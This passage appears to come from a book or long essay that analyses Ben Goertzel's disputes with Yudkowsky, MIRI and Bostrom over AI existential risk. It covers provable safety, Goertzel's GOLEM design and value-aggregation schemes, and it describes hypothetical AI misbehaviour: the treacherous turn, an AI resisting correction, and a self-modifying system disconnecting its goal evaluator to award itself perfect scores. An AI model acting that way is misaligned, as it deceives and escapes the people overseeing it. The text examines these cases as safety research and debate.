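Goertzel's best point was that showing something is possible is very different from showing it is likely. Each step of an argument can look convincing while the conclusion remains doubtful. Suppose the scary idea needs all four premises Goertzel listed, and someone gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For that chance to reach 90%, confidence in each premise would have to average about 97%. The Institute's supporters spoke as if they were at least that sure.

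Winning this point did not settle much, because a 41% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop most projects, and few people would board an aeroplane with a 4% chance of crashing.

Some LessWrong participants thought the high probability needed no special premises about minds, and pointed to ordinary software. Programs nearly always have bugs in whatever their makers have not tested, and nobody can test in advance how a self-improving AI will behave once it is far more capable than its testers. One sceptic replied that the AI could fix its own bugs, as programming tools already help to do. He was told that an AI with a bug in its goals would have no reason to fix it, because nothing would be wrong by the standard of those goals. This is a better argument than the one about random minds, since it concerns machines that people build with care, but it doesn't show whether a typical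 bug in an AI's values would be fatal or merely bad.

Others retreated to the view that even a small risk of extinction deserves great effort to prevent it. One participant compared this with a dispute over climate change. The economist Martin Weitzman had shown that if we are uncertain about our own estimates of risk, the expected cost of a catastrophe can become infinite, and concluded that we should spend more on prevention. His critic Jim Manzi replied that by this logic someone who knew nothing should spend everything on the least understood danger. The participant concluded that ignorance cannot justify giving up the benefits of AGI, any more than it can justify a campaign against murderous aliens. The comparison with aliens is fair up to a point, but it overlooks the fact that people were trying to build AGI.

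Goertzel thought people would also die if AGI were delayed, because advanced AGI might cure diseases that kill people every day. He suspected that AGI was humanity's best hope of surviving its other inventions. He answered the charge about the Holocaust by joking that people who hold back beneficial AGI are killing his grandma.

A rough calculation shows how strong this argument is. A LessWrong participant put the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, which is about 55 million a year. Suppose AGI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. About seven billion people were alive in 2010, so about 0.8% of them would die during a year's delay. The delay would therefore save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. Goertzel would have to reply that waiting is itself dangerous,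 because other technologies may destroy us first or a careless project may finish before a careful one. Several LessWrong participants shared the second worry. One described the risk as U-shaped, because too little rigour ensures disaster and too much ensures that a less rigorous project wins.

### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

The Institute's best-known supporters did not produce the argument Goertzel asked for. LessWrong participants offered a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky and a collection of links, but critics replied that neither made the case from start to finish. Michael Anissimov, who worked at the Institute, promised Goertzel a rigorous version but had not delivered it by March 2012.

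Goertzel, by then irritated, told Muehlhauser about the 2010 Rutgers University class where Salamon had given her estimate for random minds as a guest lecturer. She had said that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. Goertzel objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, then raise it with care. As he remembered it, Salamon fell back on saying that the risk was at least above zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he had had much the same conversation with Yudkowsky, Vassar and others over the years.

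Goertzel asked the Institute to repudiate the claim, prove it, or admit that it was a shared intuition without a rigorous argument behind it. Muehlhauser more or less chose the last option. He confirmed that the view was common at the Institute and said that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He found this as frustrating as Goertzel did and hoped to write one, though he acknowledged that working through it might change his mind.

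Muehlhauser and Salamon had recently defended a weaker claim in their paper "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. Goertzel called this almost obvious and complained that people at the Institute said far more extreme things in conversation.

In the second part of the dialogue, Muehlhauser moved on from random minds and defended the Institute's picture of how an AI's goals work. He and Goertzel discussed two theses from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis, which Armstrong also defended, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis, a more abstract version of Omohundro's drives, holds that certain intermediate aims are useful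 for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Goertzel proposed an "interdependency thesis" that, whatever is possible in principle, a system's intelligence and its goals strongly influence each other in the actual world. His recurring example was a superintelligence that wants to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He thought this goal was stupid, and that a highly intelligent system able to change its goals through experience would be very unlikely to end up with it. He also doubted that explicit goals alone could drive any real mind, because pursuing them takes a lot of computation. He expected the mind's other processes to gradually carry it away from such a goal.

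Muehlhauser asked why a system that judges changes by its present goal would consider that goal stupid. Goertzel also doubted that a superintelligence would care only about calculating the digits of pi, but a commenter pointed out that some people happily devote their lives to pi.

Goertzel's suggestion that goals would drift is a more serious argument than his intuition about stupid goals, but it does not support his side. An AGI could drift away from kindness as easily as from the Mickey Mouse goal, and Goertzel had used this possibility against Yudkowsky in 2002. To reassure anyone, he needed a reason to think that goals drift in a good direction.

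They also disagreed about Omohundro's drives. Goertzel thought the argument held only if many separate AIs competed for resources, so that those seeking power and safety survived. Muehlhauser replied, I think rightly, that it requires only an agent that makes plans. A delivery robot could work out that it must stay in one piece to deliver a parcel, even if it had no ancestors that competed to survive. Goertzel's better reply was that a superhuman mind might not be trying to maximise anything. He compared someone who saw it as an optimiser to a dog who saw a human as an "eating and mating power". But he was designing OpenCog around explicit goals, and he later called it far more goal-driven than any human being, so his own system is a poor example of a mind exempt from the argument.

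At the end of the exchange, Goertzel said that intuition was guiding the reasoning on both sides. He felt strongly that a well-raised OpenCog would be benevolent, but could argue only that this was plausible. He also observed that a rough intuition is enough to start a project, whereas stopping someone else's takes an overwhelming argument or a good deal of hysteria. Societies usually do work this way, but they make exceptions. For example, a company must show that a new drug is reasonably safe before selling it.

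Some readers thought Goertzel was inconsistent because he expected an intelligence explosion, agreed that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything we value, and still went on building AGI. One asked whether he was almost sure his own design would trigger a good explosion, or thought somebody would build AGI anyway and that his design was the best chance. He gave versions of both answers. He did not believe that humanity would voluntarily halt technology, and he expected AGI to protect us from other dangers. Building a risky machine to avoid a greater risk is consistent, but it would be justified only if his project made a good outcome more likely than it would be without him, and his evidence was weakest on this point. He said he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would probably destroy humanity.

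### Hanson, Kurzweil, Bostrom and the review of 2015

In the 2010 post, Goertzel claimed that most of the knowledgeable futurists who knew the Institute's views well rejected the scary idea. He named Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Bostrom. The claim fits Hanson, who doubted that a single unnoticed machine would take over the world. It is also plausible for Kurzweil, who forecast human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045, because a sixteen-year gap is too long for a hard takeoff.

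Bostrom's support for Goertzel's position is more doubtful. Bostrom's earlier paper on the ethics of advanced AI urged designers to make a superintelligence friendly and warned of disaster if they failed. Goertzel could fairly say that Bostrom had not put a very high probability on that disaster, but citing Bostrom as evidence that the worry was eccentric would be unfair, as Bostrom's next book made much clearer.

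In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain enough of a lead to shape the future, could have almost any final goal, and would probably have reasons to gather resources without limit. He concluded that human extinction could easily follow. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. In one of his examples of a goal going wrong, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into constant grins. When told not to touch the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

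In a long review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) wrote that the book presented the scary idea more rigorously and soberly than the Institute had, but with no stronger arguments. He thought nearly all its main ideas had come from Yudkowsky. He summarised Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views in six statements and accepted the first four: that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improving machines are a likely path to it, that their future course will usually be hard to predict, and that a human-level AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up pursuing different ones. He partly accepted the fifth, that these new goals would have little to do with human values, and mostly rejected the conclusion that humanity would quite likely die as a result.

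This was a large concession, because in 2010 Goertzel had denied that human value was fragile and had no strong sense of how an apparently friendly AGI would turn out. Now he thought its friendly goals would probably not last. His optimism therefore depended heavily on what an AGI with other goals would do to us. He suggested that very advanced AGIs might occupy themselves somewhere beyond our perception and leave us alone, but admitted that we could no more know this than ants can know whether settlers will destroy their colonies.

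Much of the review attacked Bostrom's choice of words. Goertzel compared the orthogonality thesis to the possibility that your head will reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, which physics allows but nobody worries about. When Bostrom wrote that certain intermediate aims would suit a "wide range" of goals, Goertzel asked whether this meant 90% of them or 0.01%. He also complained that Bostrom had titled a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" when his answer amounted to "maybe", and had written no chapter asking whether the default was utopia.

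These complaints have some merit, since Bostrom gave no figures. But Goertzel was inconsistent about what Bostrom claimed. Early in the review, he said Bostrom believed superintelligence would very likely lead to terrible outcomes unless people met very specific conditions. Later he said Bostrom never stated that AGI built in the ordinary way would probably kill everyone.

Goertzel also offered a new argument against Omohundro's drives. He thought an AGI that was free to create successors utterly unlike itself would outcompete one that insisted on preserving its identity and goals. But the winners would then be systems concerned only with creating the most powerful successors they can, and people would be no safer among them than among AGIs that preserve their goals.

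The review also raised a political dispute. Bostrom had considered an international project that kept its scientists physically isolated, and noted that in principle the whole world could sponsor a project that employed only one scientist. Goertzel called this approach "Friendly AI vanguardism". He quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who saw it as "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few in charge. Tsegaye's question about power is a good one, but it has no bearing on whether AGI would kill us. Giving everyone access to AGI does not remove the danger if it is as great as Bostrom feared.

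Goertzel credited Bostrom with separating what is good for one person from what is good for humanity. It mattered a great deal to Goertzel whether a benevolent AGI arrived in 2030 or 2300, because he might live to see 2030, but the difference might be small for humanity as a whole. Goertzel recognized that this weakened his joke about his grandma, but replied that humanity might need AGI's help to survive the next century.

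### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Institute (by then called MIRI), presented the scary idea to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they claimed that the major AI companies were trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read a draft, saw the book as continuing a warning Yudkowsky had given for decades. In his piece of the same title, Aaronson summarised the warning as an AI killing everyone in pursuit of "whatever strange goal it ended up with".

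The book went a long way toward meeting Goertzel's old demand for an argument in one place. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* reported that the book mostly supplied the simple, clear case that the reviewer had found lacking in Yudkowsky's million or more words online. Other AI builders had shared Goertzel's complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that critics accused them of work that would destroy the world, yet had no standard argument they could respond to. They thought the book came closer to one than anything else.

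Yudkowsky and Soares held that companies grow modern AIs by training rather than crafting them piece by piece, so nobody chooses exactly what an AI ends up wanting. This argument does not depend on random minds. They compared training with evolution, which shaped people to seek nourishing food, yet people also enjoy sweeteners with no calories. The training worked, but technology later let people satisfy the desire it created without getting the nourishment.

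In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel said his response had "largely the same upshot" as his 2010 post. Clark (2025) shared Goertzel's essay approvingly with a futurist mailing list on 1 October, in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*. Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky had visited his company Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Yudkowsky had also shown him Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was developing for building AGI. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky had since alternated between believing that only he himself could build safe AGI and believing that anyone who built it would kill everyone.

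Goertzel repeated that people will not pick minds at random, but will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and a purpose of serving at least some humans. That was a fair answer to Salamon in 2010, but it does not answer the argument from training, which is about the minds that people try to shape. He also argued that intelligence and compassion go together in nature, since mammals are generally smarter and more compassionate than reptiles. But mammals also care for their young, which may explain much of their compassion. A machine would have no such history of parental care unless its makers found a substitute.

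Goertzel accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader corrected him, noting that they predicted doom if anyone built superintelligence with anything remotely like current technologies. Goertzel might have used this distinction himself, since he doubted that language models could become AGI and was building a different system, Hyperon, designed for self-understanding and moral agency. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not have exempted Hyperon, because they thought both the methods and the understanding of AI at the time were inadequate.

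In a later debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira drew out how far Goertzel's views had moved on some points. Goertzel expected human-level AGI around 2029 and a significantly superhuman one within another six to twelve months, or perhaps sooner. He thought it might take that long only because the AGI would be cautious about altering itself. Asked for his probability of doom, he gave π percent, as a joke about the worthlessness of such numbers.

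Goertzel still called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading", but when Shapira restated it as the claim that a very intelligent AI with repellent values is possible, he said this was probably true. He had also tried to prove that a nasty superintelligence would become kind, but had not convinced himself. He thought he had a reasonably rigorous argument that an AGI that was already compassionate and had the right design would probably stay compassionate. This is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 2001, and it reverses Goertzel's 2015 concession. It also means people have to get the AGI's initial values right.

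Goertzel did not expect this to be very hard. He compared it to parenting and said his three adult children had turned out to be nice people. Shapira asked how much of their compassion had been built in. Goertzel agreed that children are born with the capacity for compassion and said designers would have to give an AGI the right architecture and goals before raising it. Parents do not have to design a child's brain, so the comparison covers only the easier part of the work.

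Shapira also asked Goertzel whether he would turn a dial that halved the time everyone needed to make their next research breakthrough. Goertzel said he would, because he expected his own group to reach AGI first and doubling everyone's speed would not change the order. But turning the dial would also halve the time for checking whether the winner's AGI was as kind as it seemed. Goertzel thought the most dangerous period would come just after the first human-level AGI, especially if rival governments each had one and raced to upgrade it.

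### Where the two sides part

By the time of that debate, the speed of takeoff was no longer a large disagreement, and neither side had ever denied that AGI could cause human extinction. They still disagreed about these points:

- How close an AGI's values must be to ours. Yudkowsky thinks a small omission can ruin everything, while Goertzel expects a broadly compassionate AGI to be good enough.
- What training gives an AGI. Goertzel expects a suitable design and upbringing to produce real concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect present methods to produce desires that nobody intended, even if the AGI behaves well at first.
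- What an AGI with other goals would do. On Omohundro's argument, it would want our resources and would resist correction. Goertzel thinks this projects human motives onto minds that may not pursue goals in any sense we would recognise.
- Whether experiments on weaker systems can settle the matter in time. Goertzel proposed to study even the treacherous turn this way, by testing when limited AIs turn on their makers. For the Institute, an AI's good behaviour while it is weak says little about what it will do once nobody can stop it.
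- What happens if people wait. Goertzel believes that humanity may well destroy itself without AGI's help, so he wants strong evidence before anyone stops. Yudkowsky and Soares consider AGI the greater danger and want the evidence before anyone builds it.

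## Whether safety can be proved and human values combined

Supporters of the scary idea condemned any AGI whose makers could not prove its design safe, but according to Goertzel they rarely explained what "provably" meant. In the post that IEET republished, he pointed out that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only if certain assumptions hold. A provably safe AGI might therefore be one whose safety follows from mathematics plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He asked whether that party would be the great majority of scientists or the Institute.

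### What a proof would cover

Yudkowsky had a narrower kind of proof in mind, which Goertzel (2010) quotes him describing in *Chinese Parent Theorem*. It would show that the AI tries to achieve a certain goal as well as it can, given its beliefs, and that it keeps this property whenever it modifies itself. The property includes its own preservation, so each version of the AI would have to be as careful about its successor as the previous version was about it. The proof would concern only the AI's thinking, which takes place in the orderly environment of a computer chip, and would not be "proof of a physically good outcome".

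Researchers at the Institute illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Inspecting its program could not have shown that it would beat him, but might have shown that it was searching for winning positions rather than losing ones. For an AGI, this kind of proof would rule out only a change in its goals. The AGI could still do great harm through a false belief, just as a doctor who wants to cure a patient might prescribe a drug that turns out to be poisonous.

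Goertzel objected that proofs are about ideal computers, while real ones obey physical laws that we understand imperfectly. A proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when scientists revise their theories. He added that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat us. These are good objections to a guarantee that everything will turn out well, but they are weaker against Yudkowsky's version, which needs physics only to ensure that chips carry out their instructions. Existing chips would keep working even if physicists adopted a new theory. But if the AGI designed new hardware for itself, someone would have to extend the proof to that hardware too.

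Defining the goal is a greater obstacle. Proving that an AGI will keep pursuing a goal requires stating the goal precisely, and Goertzel doubted that anyone could state "safety" or "Friendliness" precisely enough. He thought people understand human values mostly through habit, empathy and memories of particular events. The kind of upbringing he planned for an AGI also makes guarantees difficult.

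In Sotala and Yampolskiy's example of how a simple formula could go wrong, a machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted whatever was easiest to provide. A proof of stability could make this mistake worse, because the machine would keep the faulty goal through every redesign unless the goal also included accepting correction.

Goertzel also strongly suspected, from neuroscience and his own work on AGI designs, that a mind with realistic computing power cannot be highly intelligent without being somewhat unpredictable. But a mind's aim can be predictable even when its choices are not. Everybody knew Deep Blue was playing to win, even though few people could have foreseen its moves. The objection has more force against a system that rewrites itself. If it relies on shortcuts that usually work, one of them may eventually damage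 its goal, and a safety proof would have to rule this out even for shortcuts that nobody has invented yet. The Institute had not shown how to construct such a proof, though Goertzel did not show that it was impossible.

Goertzel and Pitt thought a proof would probably also require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. If the proof depended on the AGI's surroundings, someone would have to describe those mathematically, even though there is no complete and consistent theory of physics.

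### GOLEM

Goertzel nevertheless designed an AGI, GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture), that he considered closer to provably Friendly than anything the Institute had made public. A meta-architecture is a framework that engineers can put around different AI systems, such as OpenCog. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) offered "an informal but careful argument" that such a system could keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. He wanted the system to be probably beneficial and almost surely not destructive.

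He had already written about GOLEM in 2010, and what appears to be its first version is in his *Chinese Parent Theorem* post from March of that year. A Chinese friend had told him that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. Goertzel realised that his design already had a part with this job, the Goal Evaluator. It had seven parts in all:

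| Part | What it does | Can the AGI replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Scores each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal | No |
| Historical Repository | Stores the AGI's past states and actions, and facts about its surroundings | It grows as the AGI gains experience |
| Operating Program | Decides what the AGI does | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely an operating program is to lead to a given future | Yes |
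| Searcher | Looks for programs that score better on a given measure | Yes |
| Tester | Checks how well a Predictor would have forecast the past | No |
| Metaprogram | Manages the search, installs the best programs and divides computing power between the tasks | No |

Suppose the AGI runs a town's reservoir. The Metaprogram first has the Searcher look for better Predictors. The Tester gives each candidate records up to a past date, has it forecast what happened next, and compares the forecast with the later records. The Metaprogram also looks for better Searchers, which it judges by the quality of the programs they find.

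It then chooses an Operating Program. For each candidate P, the Predictor estimates the probability of every possible future W, and the Goal Evaluator gives that future a score G(W). The candidate's value is the average score weighted by probability:

V(P) = Σ Pr(W | P) × G(W)

Suppose the Goal Evaluator gives 10 points to a year of plentiful water, 0 to a year of shortages and −100 to a year with a deadly flood. The present program has an 80% chance of plenty and a 20% chance of shortages, so its expected score is 8. A candidate that keeps the reservoir fuller has a 97% chance of plenty and a 3% chance of a flood, so its expected score is 9.7 − 3 = 6.7, and the Metaprogram keeps the present program.

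A candidate might disconnect the Goal Evaluator and give itself perfect scores forever. A reader of the post thought the first thing to prove about such a system was that it would not do this. Goertzel's safeguard was to make preserving the architecture part of the goal. The existing Goal Evaluator would then give a low score to any future without that architecture, and the Metaprogram would reject the candidate. This safeguard again uses Hall's algebra, here by fixing in place the parts that judge candidates.

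Goertzel thought someone could very likely prove that the system would keep its architecture while pursuing its goal if the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He got partway through a proof before turning to more practical work.

Both assumptions leave out much of the danger. An AGI far more intelligent than its makers might be able to interfere with its own hardware. Unless the Predictor detected that a program would do this, the preservation goal would not stop the AGI from installing it. But the Tester can check the Predictor only against the past, and the programs that matter most may do things that no earlier program could. The search also makes errors more dangerous. If the Searcher examines a million programs, the one with the highest predicted value may be the one whose faults the Predictor most underestimates.

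If engineers also build the Goal Evaluator on this plan, it needs its own evaluator, a "Chinese Grandparent". Goertzel saw that the series of evaluators must end with something else, perhaps a person, fixed code or a summary of human values, though he hoped it would not be a bureaucratic government committee.

He now thought that preserving a precisely defined goal would probably not be very hard if engineers put modest limits on self-modification. He had been much more doubtful in 2002, but that was about Yudkowsky's AI, which could rewrite everything. The harder problem was to build a Goal Evaluator that would change a goal's details as the world changed but keep its spirit, because what counts as the spirit of a goal is a matter of opinion. An AGI asked in 1900 to keep the streets safe for horses, for example, would have had to work out what people wanted once cars arrived.

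Goertzel did not plan to build GOLEM soon, because he considered it "horribly computationally inefficient" compared with OpenCog. The number of possible programs makes an exhaustive search impractical. There are 2¹⁰⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, about as much information as a dozen typed characters. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need some 40,000 years to finish, and a useful AGI would need a vastly longer program.

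Goertzel said engineers could instead use rules of thumb to search a small part of this space. But it was unclear what assumptions would let them prove anything interesting about this version without extremely complicated mathematics. Nobody had a proof for it, although it might be practical to build, and the version most open to proof was impractical. In his 2024 paper on metagoals, Goertzel was still looking for an approach that was both formally sound and practical.

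### CEV, CAV and CBV

GOLEM would preserve almost any goal that someone could define, so its makers would still have to choose one. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a Friendly AI start from what humanity would want under better conditions. He expected to revise the details and had a new insight within two days, but he thought the paper was still close to the mark.

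Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. It includes only the wishes on which these improved versions of us would agree. The AI would also have to extrapolate and interpret our wishes as we would want it to.

Yudkowsky gave the example of Fred, who decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. An AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. If Fred felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky did not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

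Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, rewrote the story to show what troubled him about it. In his version, Fred decides to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy, but he believes sex appeal is no reason to marry and hopes to outgrow lust. The AI finds that Susie reminds Fred of his mother and concludes that he does not really want to marry her. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that treated him this way.

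The parody works partly because a bad marriage is mainly Fred's own mistake to make, whereas Steve has not consented to being murdered. Most people would want an AI to stop the murder, but it could do so for Steve's sake without deciding what Fred really wants.

Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), starts from what people want now. He called a person's goals and beliefs together a "gobs", because a goal often makes sense only in the light of certain beliefs. Someone who wants to drain a swamp to prevent malaria, for instance, believes that the swamp causes it. CAV also needs a way to measure how far apart two of these sets are. A computer then looks for the single set that does best on four criteria:

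- it is logically consistent;
- it is compact, meaning that a short description can express it;
- it is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold;
- the evidence supports its beliefs.

Goertzel left open how to weigh these criteria, how to average the similarities and how to measure evidence. He considered this an advantage because thoughtful people could produce a family of goal systems and argue about which to use. He also wanted facts to count but not always override people's attitudes, because nobody can reliably predict how someone who has built a life around a false belief would respond to the truth.

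By 2012, he and Pitt thought the name misled people into expecting an average, so they recast the idea as coherent blended volition (CBV). They hoped people with opposing views would reach this blend through long discussion. It would be compact and harmonious, and would keep enough of the essential elements of each side's views for that side to accept it.

Goertzel and Pitt explained how CEV and CAV differ with the example of Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV would leave out the desire because of Bob's aspiration. CAV would also leave it out, but only because few other people presumably share it and it would not fit a compact, consistent model of human values. Under CBV, whether the desire was included would depend on whether it was essential to Bob's outlook and whether the others could accept a blend that contained it.

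CAV gives a different answer when the prejudice is common. For example, 90 Martian refugees might ask to settle in a village of three people, Bob, Carol and Dan. Bob and Carol find Martians disgusting and want to admit none, though both wish they were fairer to strangers. Dan wants to admit all 90. Nobody is mistaken about the facts, so evidence does not settle the disagreement. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can ignore compactness and apply CAV only to the number each person wants today.

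If CAV minimises the average distance from these numbers, it gives 0, because any higher number moves further from two people to get closer to one. If it minimises the average *squared* distance, which penalises large disagreements more, it gives 30. Goertzel left this choice open. Under CEV, if Bob and Carol would become the fair people they wish to be, all three would agree on 90.

To make a blend, somebody has to find out why the villagers care. Suppose Bob and Carol mostly want to keep their streets quiet and their customs unchanged, while Dan wants the Martians to be safe. They might agree to give the Martians land for their own village across the river and share a weekly market with them.

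| Method | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAV, average distance | What each person wants today | Admit nobody |
| CAV, average squared distance | What each person wants today | Admit 30 |
| CEV | What each would want as the person they wish to be | Admit all 90 |
| CBV | What matters most to each | House all 90 in a separate village |

### Who counts, and which wishes

The village did not ask the 90 Martians what they wanted. If each of them also wants all 90 to settle, then 91 of the 93 people and Martians agree, and CAV gives 90 by the first measure and about 88 by the second. Whom to include therefore matters more here than which formula to use. CAV is defined for a given population, so it offers no way to decide this. CEV and CBV have the same difficulty, because somebody must decide whose wishes to extrapolate or whose agreement to seek. For humanity, that means deciding whether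 to include children, future generations, animals and perhaps AGIs themselves.

Counting everyone equally may also be unfair. Ed Porter, a reader of Goertzel's CAV post, pointed out that a wish that matters greatly to a minority should sometimes outweigh a weaker wish of the majority. Another reader, Tim Tyler, doubted that the builders of a superintelligence would hold all citizens in equal regard. Tyler's objection is political, and no definition of human values can answer it, because the builders would have to want to use that definition.

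With CEV, the AI also has to decide how far to extrapolate. Bob might first lose his disgust for Martians, then lose interest in village life, and finally decide that nobody should own land. Goertzel thought there might be many possible future Freds, depending on chance events and on which parts of his character prevailed, and that the present Fred might not recognise all of them as himself. An AI that averaged these Freds would need a rule for averaging them, and whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie might depend on that rule. Yudkowsky's requirement that wishes converge reduces this problem, but CEV may offer little guidance if people's wishes diverge as they grow.

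Goertzel had used PLN, a program for reasoning with probabilities, to repair inconsistent sets of beliefs by changing one belief at a time. The result was sometimes very different from the original set, even when a consistent set existed close to the original. He acknowledged that this process is related to CEV but not the same, and a program that repairs beliefs provides little evidence about how people mature. But his experiments show that a series of reasonable corrections can lead to beliefs very different from the original ones.

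His deeper objection was that people become themselves partly by outgrowing their illusions. If an AI works out in advance what Fred will learn about Susie and arranges the world accordingly, Fred never learns it for himself. CAV would summarise humanity as it is and then change as people change.

The drawback, as Goertzel admitted, is that CAV takes on more of people's faults. In a society where most people accepted slavery, it might accept slavery too. The evidence criterion would count against false beliefs about the enslaved, but not against their owners' desire for free labour. Goertzel suggested using only the values people show in a reflective mood, which would exclude those of someone in a rage, and teaching people to reflect more before their values are measured. A slave owner could still favour slavery when calm, though, and Goertzel conceded that using only reflective moods fell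 far short of the reflection involved in CEV.

CBV gives the enslaved some protection if they are included, because they can refuse a blend that keeps them in slavery. But the owners can also refuse a blend that frees them. If neither side gives way, there is no blend, and slavery continues unless someone acts without the owners' consent.

A practical advantage of CAV is that programmers could have tested a simple version in 2010 on software agents with explicit goals and beliefs. Goertzel hoped to apply it to humanity as a whole by having computers read people's values from brain scans, perhaps within a few decades. Tyler asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived before that was possible. Surveys and conversations could replace the scans, but people do not always know their values or report them honestly.

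Goertzel suggested that a GOLEM-like system could use CAV as its Goal Evaluator. The AGI would then take its goals from people whose desires it was helping to change. He expected the AGI and the people to evolve in unpredicted directions, and welcomed this as a way for humans to grow gradually into something greater. But if the Goal Evaluator scores each future by the values people would hold in it, the AGI has an incentive to make people easier to please, as in Sotala and Yampolskiy's example. Scoring every future by today's values removes that incentive, but it makes Bob and Carol's prejudice part of the goal that the rest of the design is meant to preserve.

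## The proposal for an AI nanny

Goertzel expected attempts to ban AGI to fail, and in 2011 he admitted that nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly. His essay *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), republished by IEET from *H+ Magazine*, proposes building a mildly superhuman AI to watch over the world and stop anyone from creating something more dangerous. The AI would hand over control within 200 years, and Goertzel hoped that by then people would know how to bring about a good singularity.

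### Goertzel's case for a temporary guardian

Goertzel was worried about people as well as machines. He asked readers to consider what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training could do in a couple of decades if they joined terrorists who wanted to bring down civilisation. He saw a clear trend of technology letting people do more damage with less money, education and intelligence.

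Goertzel found the existing proposals inadequate. Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and developing the rest. Goertzel doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce this without some kind of nanny. The writers Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted people to give up far more, but Goertzel thought that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would take advantage rather than follow suit. His friend Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, expected machines to make humanity obsolete and encouraged people to welcome successors who might be wiser and kinder. Goertzel pointed out that an accident might wipe out humanity and leave no successors. Friendly AI would satisfy nearly everyone, but he thought it would take astounding breakthroughs, whereas human-level AI and synthetic organisms might need only a series of moderate ones.

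His argument for a nanny has five premises:

1. People cannot practically halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. A nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI with a predictably high chance of launching a good singularity.
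5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel called the last premise a value judgement and considered the others likely but not certain. Other writers have shared his doubts about restraint. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) wanted humanity to delay building such machines until someone could show that they were stable and obedient, but he saw little reason in the historical record to expect such restraint.

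Goertzel compared the nanny to government, which he disliked but thought necessary. Stone Age people had managed without government because they were few and had few dangerous technologies. Later technologies made government both necessary and possible, and he thought the same would be true of the nanny.

Goertzel concluded that trying to build an AI nanny was "probably a good idea", though he wrote that the idea irritated him because he loved freedom and wanted the singularity immediately. He called the essay a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms, and asked readers to think about how to engineer a nanny and to look for better alternatives.

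Goertzel returned to the idea in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, in a response to *The Singularity*, an article by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that human-level AI would lead to AI smarter than people, and then to AI far beyond them, unless a "defeater" intervened, such as a catastrophe or a shortage of resources. A defeater could also be "motivational", as when people or AIs lose interest in building a successor or decide against it. Chalmers thought a motivational defeater was the most likely to prevent a singularity in the next few centuries.

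In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel (2012) offered the nanny as a plausible example. People would build an AI somewhat smarter than themselves and use it to prevent the next step. He presented this as an exploration, and considered a nanny that would either delay the singularity or prevent it forever. The permanent version conflicts with the fifth premise of his essay.

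### What the nanny would consist of

Goertzel's essay lists the nanny's features without explaining the purpose of each, but most of the purposes are easy to infer:

| Feature | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Intelligence above the human level, but not dramatically so | People outwit the nanny, or it becomes too powerful for them to understand |
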